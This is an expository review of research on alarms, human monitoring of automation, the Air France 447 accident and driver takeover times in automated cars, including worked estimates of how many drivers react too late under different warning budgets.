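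Checking reduced the number of orders participants completed. In the conditions where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They were also more willing to risk reworking a good container than letting a faulty one through, although the penalties were equal. When 90 per cent of alarms were true, they often accepted a 10 per cent risk of needless rework, but when 10 per cent were true, they would not accept the same risk of missing a fault. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, or that people generally feel better about a mistake made by following a machine's advice than about one made by ignoring it.

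In a third experiment, with 60 participants, nearly doubling the time needed for a check brought back little of the cry-wolf effect. Only three people ignored more than 80 per cent of the alarms. The fourth experiment, also with 60 participants, restored the shorter check but added another task, which had a larger effect. When 90 per cent of alarms were false, participants ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. When 70 per cent were false, most people still checked.

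These results are fairly strong evidence that design changes what people do. The comparison between people with and without a check button is across separate experiments, so it is weaker than one within a single randomised trial. But the difference is large, and the participants and tasks were very similar. The experiments also show that a check button helps less when people are too busy to use it.

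Manzey and colleagues draw two conclusions about alarms that nobody can check. If more than half are true, people will answer nearly all of them anyway, so the machine might as well respond by itself. If fewer are true and ignoring a true one would be disastrous, operators should have firm orders to answer every alarm. Airlines usually give pilots such orders for warnings of an imminent collision with another aircraft.

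### Compliance and reliance

An alarm influences people both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed that users' trust in a warning system may have two parts, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as the alarm directs when it sounds, and reliance is acting as if all is well while it is silent.

In Meyer's experiment, students sorted items in a simulated production process using a warning indicator that was valid for some of them and uninformative for others. The students partly adjusted to how valid the indicator was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. These warnings were hardest to ignore when they were integrated with the display the students were judging. A designer can therefore change how people respond to a warning by moving it, even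 if its accuracy stays the same.

Meyer later argued that compliance should depend on the PPV, while reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. A false alarm gives the operator of the gas sensor a reason to doubt the next alarm, but no reason to doubt its silence. The share of the sensor's silences that are correct is 99.9 per cent at the low threshold and 99.5 per cent at the high one. Lowering the threshold should therefore make her less inclined to act when the alarm sounds and more willing to work on something else when it doesn't.

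*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two responses are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also for 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

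Students with the false-alarm system took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect one. Those without an alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same kind of failure. Across all trials, the false-alarm group was also slower and less accurate at detecting failures than the group with no alarm. Students whose alarm missed failures responded as fast as the perfect-alarm group when it did sound. They also watched the gauge closely and caught 95 per cent of the failures that the alarm missed.

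The false-alarm system was never silent during a failure, so its users had no reason to watch the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet they steered worse than the perfect-alarm group even before any alarm, which suggests they were dividing their attention. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The frequent interruptions may also have disrupted the steering.

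The study had only eight students in each group, and the analysis left out one student for very poor steering. The gap in steering between the false-alarm and missed-failure groups was too small to rule out chance, so the finding that false alarms did more harm rests mainly on the gauge task. Manzey and colleagues found no similar effect on reliance. When 90 per cent of red lights were false but 98 per cent of green lights were correct, their participants almost never checked a green light. A glance at a gauge takes less time than the eight-second check in Manzey's study, which may be why only Dixon's students kept looking.

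False alarms can also be worth having. Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to do a steering task while monitoring a display of nearby aircraft. In one experiment, the alert for possible collisions had 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In another, a lower threshold gave four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged the traffic more accurately and steered better.

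The two studies varied the error rates by very different amounts. About 72 per cent of alerts were true at the lower threshold in the pilots' experiment, compared with 56 per cent in Dixon's false-alarm group. The pilots could also see the other aircraft for themselves. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted that a slower response might be more accurate, because it is easier to tell whether two aircraft will come too close when they are nearer each other. A designer therefore can't conclude from Dixon's result that a high threshold is always better, or from the pilots' result that a low one is.

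### Air-traffic controllers

Outside the laboratory, a high false-alarm rate doesn't always make professionals ignore warnings. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined records of 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-five per cent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more of them unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly.

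A companion conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), counted 497 alerts, 47 per cent of them false. It also reported that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming closer than the rules allow.

The controllers probably behaved differently from Dixon's students because they had information besides the alerts. The accuracy of the alerts does not explain the difference, since about 55 per cent of the controllers' alerts were true, almost exactly the same share as in the false-alarm group. But the controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. An alert adds little when a controller has already seen the conflict, and she can dismiss a false one because she knows where the aircraft are. The last row of the table assumes that people cannot tell true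 alarms from false ones, which is not true of her.

This fits the second of Manzey's experiments, in which people who could check for themselves almost stopped ignoring alarms. It also fits the field study's finding that controllers relied more on the alerting system when a conflict was harder to visualise. But they also complied less with its alerts in those cases, which is harder to explain. The controllers were also trained professionals, and a missed conflict could have killed hundreds of people, whereas a student in an experiment lost a small bonus.

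The field study compared existing centres, which may differ in traffic and staff as well as in false alerts. It also provides little evidence about alarms that are almost always false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. Controllers who were unaffected by a 45 per cent false-alert rate might respond very differently to a rate of about 99 per cent.

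### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Nurses have some of the controllers' advantages, since they can look at the patient, but they face far more alarms. Alarm fatigue means that staff become desensitised to alarms and respond late, inadequately or not at all. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, remarked that many people regarded alarm fatigue as a major threat to patients, although there was little data showing it existed.

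The reliability of hospital alarms is hard to measure partly because an alarm can be correct and still not matter. A patient's oxygen level may dip and recover within seconds, leaving the nurse nothing to do. An international standard for medical equipment calls an alarm actionable if staff need to intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse a decline. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* (2025), fewer than 23 per cent of alarms in intensive care meet that standard. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and 15.3 per cent were false. The figures come from different studies, but both can be right because a valid alarm may not be actionable. A nurse deciding whether to leave another patient probably cares more about how many alarms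 are actionable than how many are valid.

For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected two months of monitor data from three Swedish emergency departments and interviewed 20 staff members. The monitors produced 396,011 alarms, with about one every 30 seconds in each of the two larger hospitals. About 85 per cent were technical, often because a sensor had lost its signal. Staff confirmed half of the most severe clinical alarms within 11 seconds and half of the less severe ones within 132 seconds.

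Staff took longer to respond when there were more alarms. The median response time rose by about one second for every five extra alarms an hour for less severe alarms, and by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for the most severe. One nurse with eight years' experience compared the situation to "the boy who cried wolf". But the researchers could not tell which alarms were true, and departments probably have more alarms when they have more patients, which leaves staff less time to answer. Some of the delay may therefore have come from workload rather than false alarms.

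Bonafide and another group of colleagues filmed 551 hours of care on a children's ward, with 38 nurses and 100 children. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

By the cost rule, answering every alarm on that ward would be worthwhile only if ignoring an actionable alarm were at least 234 times as bad as a wasted trip. It could easily be that bad when a child's life may be at risk. But there were about 21 alarms per hour of video, and a nurse who answered every one would have little time for anything else, including other patients who might need her.

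The nurses responded faster to some alarms than to others. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives a response time of 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm. Nurses took 5.5 minutes when there had been no previous alarm and 10.7 minutes when there had. Those with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more took 10.6. Bonafide and his colleagues thought the nurses were using rules of thumb to judge which alarms might be life-threatening. The slower response after an earlier alarm looks like a cry-wolf effect, although an observational study can't rule out other differences between the patients.

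Part of the remedy is to set alarm thresholds for each patient. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) identifies thresholds that do not fit the patient's condition as the main cause of false alarms. Staff in the Swedish departments said they needed to adapt thresholds to individual patients but rarely did so. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hospitals reduced heart-monitor alarms by 9 to 50 per cent by adjusting the thresholds and preparing patients' skin so that the electrodes kept a good signal.

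## Feedback while the machine is in control

When a machine does the work itself, and does it well, the person in charge of it may have nothing to do for hours. How well they cope when it fails depends partly on the feedback it gave them while it was in control.

An officer on a cargo ship at night might have to check the steering system's position against the radar as the system follows a planned route. For the first hour she does this every five minutes, and the two always agree. If the system develops a fault about once in 1,000 hours, she will make about 12,000 checks per fault at that rate. She also has paperwork to finish, so she starts checking every half hour instead.

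Her knowledge of the ship's position now becomes outdated between checks. If a fault can begin at any moment, the average wait until the next check is half the interval between checks, and that wait has risen from two and a half minutes to fifteen. She has also not steered by hand for weeks, and manual skill fades without use, as Bainbridge pointed out.

Then the system loses its satellite signal. It stops following the route and holds the ship's last heading, and a small label on the console changes from "track" to "heading". The ship moves as steadily as before while the tide pushes it towards a sandbank. To prevent an accident, the officer has to notice the label or the drift, work out where the ship is, and steer it back. The quiet hours have made each of these steps harder, an effect researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

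### Situation awareness and related terms

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The officer might know the ship's heading without realising that the ship has left the route, or realise that and still not foresee the sandbank. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990) lists where airline pilots get this knowledge: the windows, the instruments, the voices of colleagues and controllers, and their own sense of balance. A pilot using an autopilot still has these sources but has less need to use them from moment to moment.

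Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by the kind of failure that reveals them. Complacency shows when the machine fails to give advice when it should, and automation bias shows when its advice is wrong. The officer is complacent if she misses the drift because she hardly looks at the radar. She shows automation bias if she follows the system's advice to turn towards the sandbank even though her screen shows it.

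An operator who checks the machine at sensible intervals can still miss a fault through bad luck, so missing one doesn't prove she was complacent. Judging her complacent requires a standard for how often she should have checked. That standard depends on how often the machine fails, how much harm a late discovery does, and what else she had to do.

Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks a machine is in one mode but it is in another. The person may then misread what it is doing, or enter a command that means something else in that mode. A 2000 presentation by SA Technologies, a firm that studies situation awareness, gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is about 880 feet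 per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended.

### Experiments on monitoring

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop checking a machine that performs consistently. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

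After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the automated routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. They were evidently able to spot the failures, so the other tasks most likely drew their attention away. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later research, also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

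Some of the constant routines were good and others poor, which suggests that a steady record can reduce checking even if it isn't very good. There must be a limit, since Dixon's students kept watching the gauge when their alarm missed most failures.

Attention may not be the whole explanation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the program failed, low situation awareness went with slower decisions. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out an answer to passively receiving one. If they are right, the ship's officer needs to do some of the navigating herself as well as look at the display more often.

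This is one reason for automating only part of a task. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine controls. A ship's system could display the depth of the water, suggest a course, steer a course the officer had chosen, or choose the course and steer it without asking her. Endsley and Kaber explored intermediate levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), when designers had mostly treated automation as a choice between the person and the machine.

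According to the National Academies, later research found that intermediate levels of automation gave people better situation awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to solve the out-of-the-loop problem. Machines that gather and combine information cause the least trouble. Those that carry out a whole function, from collecting data to acting on it, leave people furthest out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected people's awareness, while the time spent under automatic control mainly affected their workload.

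Critics object that schemes that sort automation into levels treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders reply that the schemes give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning, and that a machine can change levels during use. Another weakness is that a level specifies how the work is divided, but not what the machine shows the person. For example, Norman's autopilot and his talkative first officer would be at the same level.

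More automation improves results while it works but can make them worse when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Less automation isn't necessarily safer, since that depends on how often the machine prevents an accident and how often it leaves someone unprepared for one. The system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, for example, may encourage complacency, but the National Academies credit it with saving several lives.

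In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) apply these findings to experts who work with AI agents. They argue that watching an agent for errors is a weak safeguard, because people become less vigilant as the agent becomes more reliable, and because the agent's behaviour affects how reliable they think it is. The argument is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and does not test whether the older findings hold for AI.

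### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using the flight recorders that search teams had raised from the seabed two years after the crash. The recordings establish most of what the instruments showed and what the pilots said and did, but they don't include the airspeed on the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot who was flying. The BEA inferred what the pilots were thinking, and mostly worded those claims as inferences.

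The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2.02 a.m. Universal Time. The copilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft, and the other copilot had 6,547. They had discussed the turbulence, warned the cabin crew, turned 12 degrees to the left and switched on the engine de-icing. The accident is therefore a poor example of complacency, although people often cite it in discussions of automation. It is more useful for studying what a machine shows pilots at the moment it stops flying, and what they can then do by hand.

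At 2:10:05 the measured airspeeds began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, which, unlike the normal mode, doesn't stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

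The pilots understood part of this at once. The flying pilot announced that he had the controls, and 11 seconds after the disconnection his colleague said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. The airline had a procedure for doubtful airspeed, but the display had no message saying that the speeds were unreliable. It showed a series of messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. BEA concluded that the crew could not logically connect these messages to what they were experiencing.

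The pilots could still tell that they were climbing. The flying pilot had pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees. His colleague noticed the climb on the instruments and told him several times to descend. BEA considered these instructions imprecise but sufficient for the moment. The flying pilot lowered the nose to about 6 degrees, but the aircraft kept climbing. It had not yet stalled when the left-hand airspeed reading became correct again after 29 seconds.

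Another display, the flight director, may have misled him. Its crossbars guide a pilot towards the path that the crew or the computers have selected. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later came back in a different mode, with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The display indicated the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. BEA thought the flying pilot may have followed the bars, believing they would keep him at cruising altitude. If so, this was mode confusion. The procedure for doubtful airspeed would have had the crew switch the bars off.

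The stall warning had sounded briefly when the autopilot disconnected. At 2:10:51 it started again and continued for 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall". The aircraft also began to shake. Neither pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and BEA could not rule out that the crew never identified the stall warning.

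The flying pilot applied full thrust but kept pulling the nose up. He later said he had the impression that they "have speed", and BEA suggested that he may have taken the noise and shaking as signs that they were flying too fast. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which was normally true. In earlier incidents involving faulty airspeed readings, crews had often said they doubted the stall warning.

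The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik explain in *The limits of almost totally safe systems* that the warning shut off below a certain airspeed to prevent false alarms. Silence would normally have meant that there was no stall, but the warning had stopped because the measured speed was too low for it to work.

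About half a minute later the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The speed readings became valid again, and the stall warning restarted. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose had caused a stall. Oliver and colleagues call this the wrong cue for the right action. BEA concluded that the warning's starts and stops made the situation more confusing for the captain, who had not seen how it began. The crew never spoke about the warning before the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, so its effect on what they did next is an inference.

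The crew played a large part in the accident. Of the six events in BEA's account of the causes, only the first concerns the airspeeds and the automatic systems, while the other five concern what the crew did or failed to do, beginning with the control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. The copilots also shared the work badly. At one point the one who wasn't flying took over the controls and the other took them back almost immediately, and neither announced it properly.

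Oliver and colleagues make two claims that go beyond the recordings. They write that the captain and the more experienced copilot eventually realised what was happening, but BEA concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall. BEA's conclusion is safer to rely on, because it rests on a full investigation of the recordings and nobody in the cockpit named the problem. Oliver and colleagues also take the accident as a sign that cockpit automation can erode pilots' mental skills. That may be true, but a single accident can't show whether these pilots had lost a skill through automated flying or had never fully acquired it.

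### What keeps people ready, and what it costs

The most obvious remedy is a continuous display of what the machine is doing. The ship's console could show the planned route and the actual position on one chart, so that the drift would appear as a growing gap. This takes up screen space and competes with other information. The National Academies point out that greater transparency helps only once someone is paying attention to the machine. The new flight director mode on Air France 447 was displayed the whole time, but people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision.

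Periods of manual control require the person to do the task as well as watch it. In the research that the National Academies reviewed, alternating manual and automatic control reduced workload, kept people more engaged during the manual periods and helped them retain their skills. However, the person usually does the job less precisely than the machine, and each change of control can cause a misunderstanding or a sudden rise in workload. Practice in ordinary conditions also doesn't prepare people for every failure. An hour of steering in open water would help the officer hold a course but teach her little about handling a failed satellite signal.

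A machine can also display how uncertain its output is. The ship's system could draw a circle around its estimated position that grows as the signal weakens. Parasuraman's participants monitored the routine better when its reliability varied. Showing people real changes in a machine's reliability might have some of the same benefit without making the machine worse, though the experiment did not test that. On Air France 447, a plain message that the airspeeds were unreliable would have pointed to the right procedure.

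The uncertainty a machine reports is useful only if it is accurate, and a machine can be wrong while reporting no uncertainty at all. If its measure of uncertainty is too sensitive, the officer will see a large circle on most nights and learn to ignore it, as people do with false alarms.

Lehle and Kaesmayr would rely less on monitoring and more on steps that the machine cannot complete alone. In their design for analysing texts such as interviews, one AI agent proposes categories, but people decide which to keep and must check the final set with others before a second agent applies it. The software enforces these steps, so a person's involvement doesn't depend on her staying alert. The steps take time, so the design suits work that can wait, but not a pilot who needs an answer within seconds because the autopilot has just disconnected.

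### Whether better training would do instead

A critic could say that this asks too much of design, and that the real fault on Air France 447 was that the pilots did not know how to handle a stall at high altitude. This is a strong objection. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to lower the nose in a stall. BEA's recommendations included changes to initial and recurrent training and to flight simulators.

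But all three pilots had practised flying with doubtful airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise had none of the messages that filled the display on the night of the accident, and BEA thought this difference might explain why they didn't connect the situation with the exercise. It also thought that pilots couldn't be trained for every way faulty airspeeds can show up. Training prepares people to recognise a pattern, so it works better if the machine presents the same pattern each time.

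Training may not fix wandering attention either. Parasuraman's participants detected failures well when they had nothing else to do, so they probably lacked attention, not ability. Lehle and Kaesmayr claim that no training can make people good at monitoring. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because a course might teach people to divide their attention better. But the officer would still have her paperwork, and she would still find nothing wrong in almost every check.

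BEA also pointed out that most pilots come close to a stall only a few times in their careers, yet the safety of the aircraft depended on them recognising the warning and recalling the right response within seconds. BEA therefore made recommendations on cockpit design as well as crew training.

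## Takeover requests in automated driving

The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash, but a driver who has to take back control on a motorway may have less than ten seconds. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers doing this, mostly in simulators, where the experimenter can choose when the takeover request comes and what form it takes.

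### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in when something goes wrong, whether or not the car warns her. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away, but she must take over when the car issues a takeover request. A Level 4 car can stop safely on its own if nobody responds.

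The driver who was reading a message when the chime sounded was therefore neglecting her job if her car was at Level 2, but doing nothing wrong if it was at Level 3. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, call Level 3 paradoxical because the driver doesn't have to watch the road but must still be ready to resume control safely. They add that the two levels can differ more in who accepts responsibility than in technology. For example, according to Clubic's *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*, Toyota is developing what it regards as Level 4 technology but will sell it as "Level 2++", a label that is not on the SAE scale.

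Much of the research on Level 3 takeovers concerns cars that hardly anyone owns yet. Honda sold the first, a version of its Legend saloon, in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW later offered Level 3 systems in Germany. It is unclear which of these were still on sale in late 2026. The systems on sale in Japan that year were Level 2, according to Clubic, and that autumn's announcements mostly concerned driver assistance or systems planned for later years. Mercedes-Benz was due to launch a new driver-assistance system in some Californian cities in December (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Volkswagen had begun testing a Level 3 system in China and hoped to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors planned to introduce its "eyes-off" system on a 2028 Cadillac (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off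 Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the motorway car is at Level 3. The driver first has to notice the chime over whatever else she is doing. She then has to look up, see the cones, and understand that they block her lane and that another car is coming up beside her. She decides whether to brake or change lanes, moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedal, and acts. If she changes lanes, she then has to steady the car.

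Takeover time is the time a person takes to resume control after a takeover request or a critical event. Researchers usually stop timing when the driver starts to act, which may be before she has avoided any hazard. Many count control as resumed once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10 per cent.

The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment by which the driver must have acted. In *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, Tanshi and Söffker (2022) describe it as the sum of the takeover time and the time needed for the manoeuvre. They gave 70 drivers a budget of 7 seconds in eight simulated situations. They judged this suitable at 80 to 130 kilometres an hour with up to two other road users, but too long for simpler situations, where drivers may ignore the warning or delay responding.

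### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The analysis included 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers or set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. These comparisons give the best evidence of cause and effect. They looked for correlations across all 520 averages. This covers more conditions but can mislead, because experiments differ in many ways at once. They also fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of variation and held the other factors constant.

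The model's baseline is a Level 3 car that sounds an alert when a collision is at most 8 seconds away. The driver is reading or watching something she isn't holding, and no other road users affect what she can do. The table gives the estimated mean takeover time when one of these conditions changes.

| Change | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| The request also includes a vibration | 1.80 s |
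| The driver has no visual side task | 1.95 s |
| She must take account of other traffic | 2.58 s |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| She is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The situation is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 s |

The comparisons within experiments mostly agree with the model. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when the request included sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, though only a few studies tested this. They were also about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Age had no consistent effect.

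Phones probably matter so much because they occupy the driver's hands. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers needed more time to move their arms from the side task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. In a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), side tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands lengthened takeover more than those that occupied only the eyes and mind. Carmakers can keep drivers' hands free by letting them read on a fixed screen instead of a phone, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

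Average takeover times probably make drivers look better prepared than they would be on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under more than one condition, so many of them had practised a takeover minutes earlier. The averages also leave out people who never reacted, since they have no takeover time. Simulators may instead lengthen takeover times, because drivers who know they cannot be hurt have less reason to hurry.

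### Why people take longer when they have longer

The time budget had one of the largest effects in the analysis. Within single experiments, drivers with a large budget took 1.35 seconds longer to take over than drivers with a small one. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. At the extremes, people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a bright red stop sign in a study by De Winter and colleagues, and drivers given a 60-second countdown by Politis and colleagues took 19.8 seconds.

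Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a driver's ability to respond quickly and her motivation to do so, a distinction they borrow from Summala's work on braking in ordinary cars. Ability sets a minimum takeover time, since a driver cannot steer before her hands reach the wheel. But most of the measured times seem to be well above that minimum, and a driver with time to spare may first check her mirrors and adjust her seat. This may also be why age made so little difference. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but a cautious older driver may take over promptly while a younger one finishes what she is reading.

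Takeover time depends on both human limits and the system's design. Two carmakers could test the same drivers, one giving 4 seconds of warning and the other 10, and reach different conclusions about how quickly people can take over. Soares and colleagues also found longer takeover times with earlier alerts in a review of 36 simulator papers, but they drew on much of the same literature, so their finding is only partly independent confirmation.

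Drivers use only part of the extra warning time. In Eriksson and Stanton's figures, each added second of warning went with roughly half a second of added takeover time. To give drivers one more second to spare, a designer would therefore have to warn them about two seconds earlier. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different experiments.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles. Takeovers seemed to go better when the time budget exceeded the time the driver needed, but worse when it was unnecessarily long. This pattern is qualitative, so the review gives no figure for the best budget. Because takeover times vary so much between drivers and situations, Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed budget. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a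 buffer.

This is sensible, but the car would have to predict the driver's takeover time before choosing her time budget, which partly determines how long she takes. A variable budget would also make the chime less predictable, and a longer budget would still require the car to detect the problem from further away.

### Seven seconds or four

*A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) compared different time budgets in a simulator. The 83 participants, whose average age was 26, did a reading task while the car drove itself. In the most dangerous situation, the car was doing 130 kilometres an hour towards a stationary vehicle, with another vehicle approaching in the next lane. One group always had 7 seconds to take over. Two other groups had 6 seconds if they met this situation on the first of their three drives and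 4 seconds if they met it on a later one, because earlier work had found that practised drivers need less time. One of these two groups also saw a picture showing where the hazard was.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 36 metres every second. In this situation, the 7-second group took an average of 3.17 seconds to take over (standard deviation 0.96 seconds). The group with shorter budgets and no picture took an average of 2.89 seconds (standard deviation 1.31 seconds).

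Turning these figures into a share of late drivers requires an assumption about how takeover times are distributed. Reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. For a mean m and standard deviation s, its parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2,

and the share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is

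1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For the 7-second group, μ is 1.11 and σ is 0.30. For the other group they are 0.97 and 0.43.

The last row of the table below also assumes that the driver brakes hard to stop on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from 130 kilometres an hour takes about 82 metres, so she must start braking at least 2.3 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed.

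| | 7-second budget | 4-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle at the request | 253 m | 144 m |
| Distance left after the mean takeover time | 138 m | 40 m |
| Drivers who have not acted by the end of the budget | 0.2% | 17% |
| Drivers who act too late to stop by braking | 7% | 83% |

The figures for 4 seconds are approximate because that group's mean and spread include the drivers who had 6 seconds. Even so, they show a difference that comparing average takeover times would miss. The two groups' averages are less than a third of a second apart, but the average driver can stop in time with only one of the two time budgets.

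Estimates of how many drivers respond very slowly depend heavily on the assumed distribution of response times. With a log-normal distribution, about 1 driver in 420 has done nothing after 7 seconds. With a normal distribution of the same mean and spread, it would be about 1 in 30,000. An experiment with a few dozen people is too small to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

The calculation pools first and later drives, which hides how much worse people can be at their first takeover, the one a new owner will face on the road. Tanshi and Söffker recorded nine accidents across all their situations, none of them in the 7-second group. Eight involved the stationary vehicle. Only two of these happened with a 4-second budget, so most drivers who were too late to stop presumably steered around it. The other six happened on the first drive, with 6 seconds, although the same log-normal curve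 implies that only 3 per cent of drivers would still have done nothing by then. If the groups were of equal size, only about 18 people with shortened budgets met the stationary vehicle on their first drive, so about a third of them crashed.

With so few drivers, the difference between 6 and 7 seconds could be due to chance. The results were clearer at a country junction, where one group had 7 seconds and the others had 5 or 4. More than 60 per cent of the drivers with shorter budgets failed to make the requested right turn, compared with under 5 per cent of the 7-second group. The group with more time also took over slightly faster here than the group with less time and no picture, so drivers do not always take longer when they have more time.

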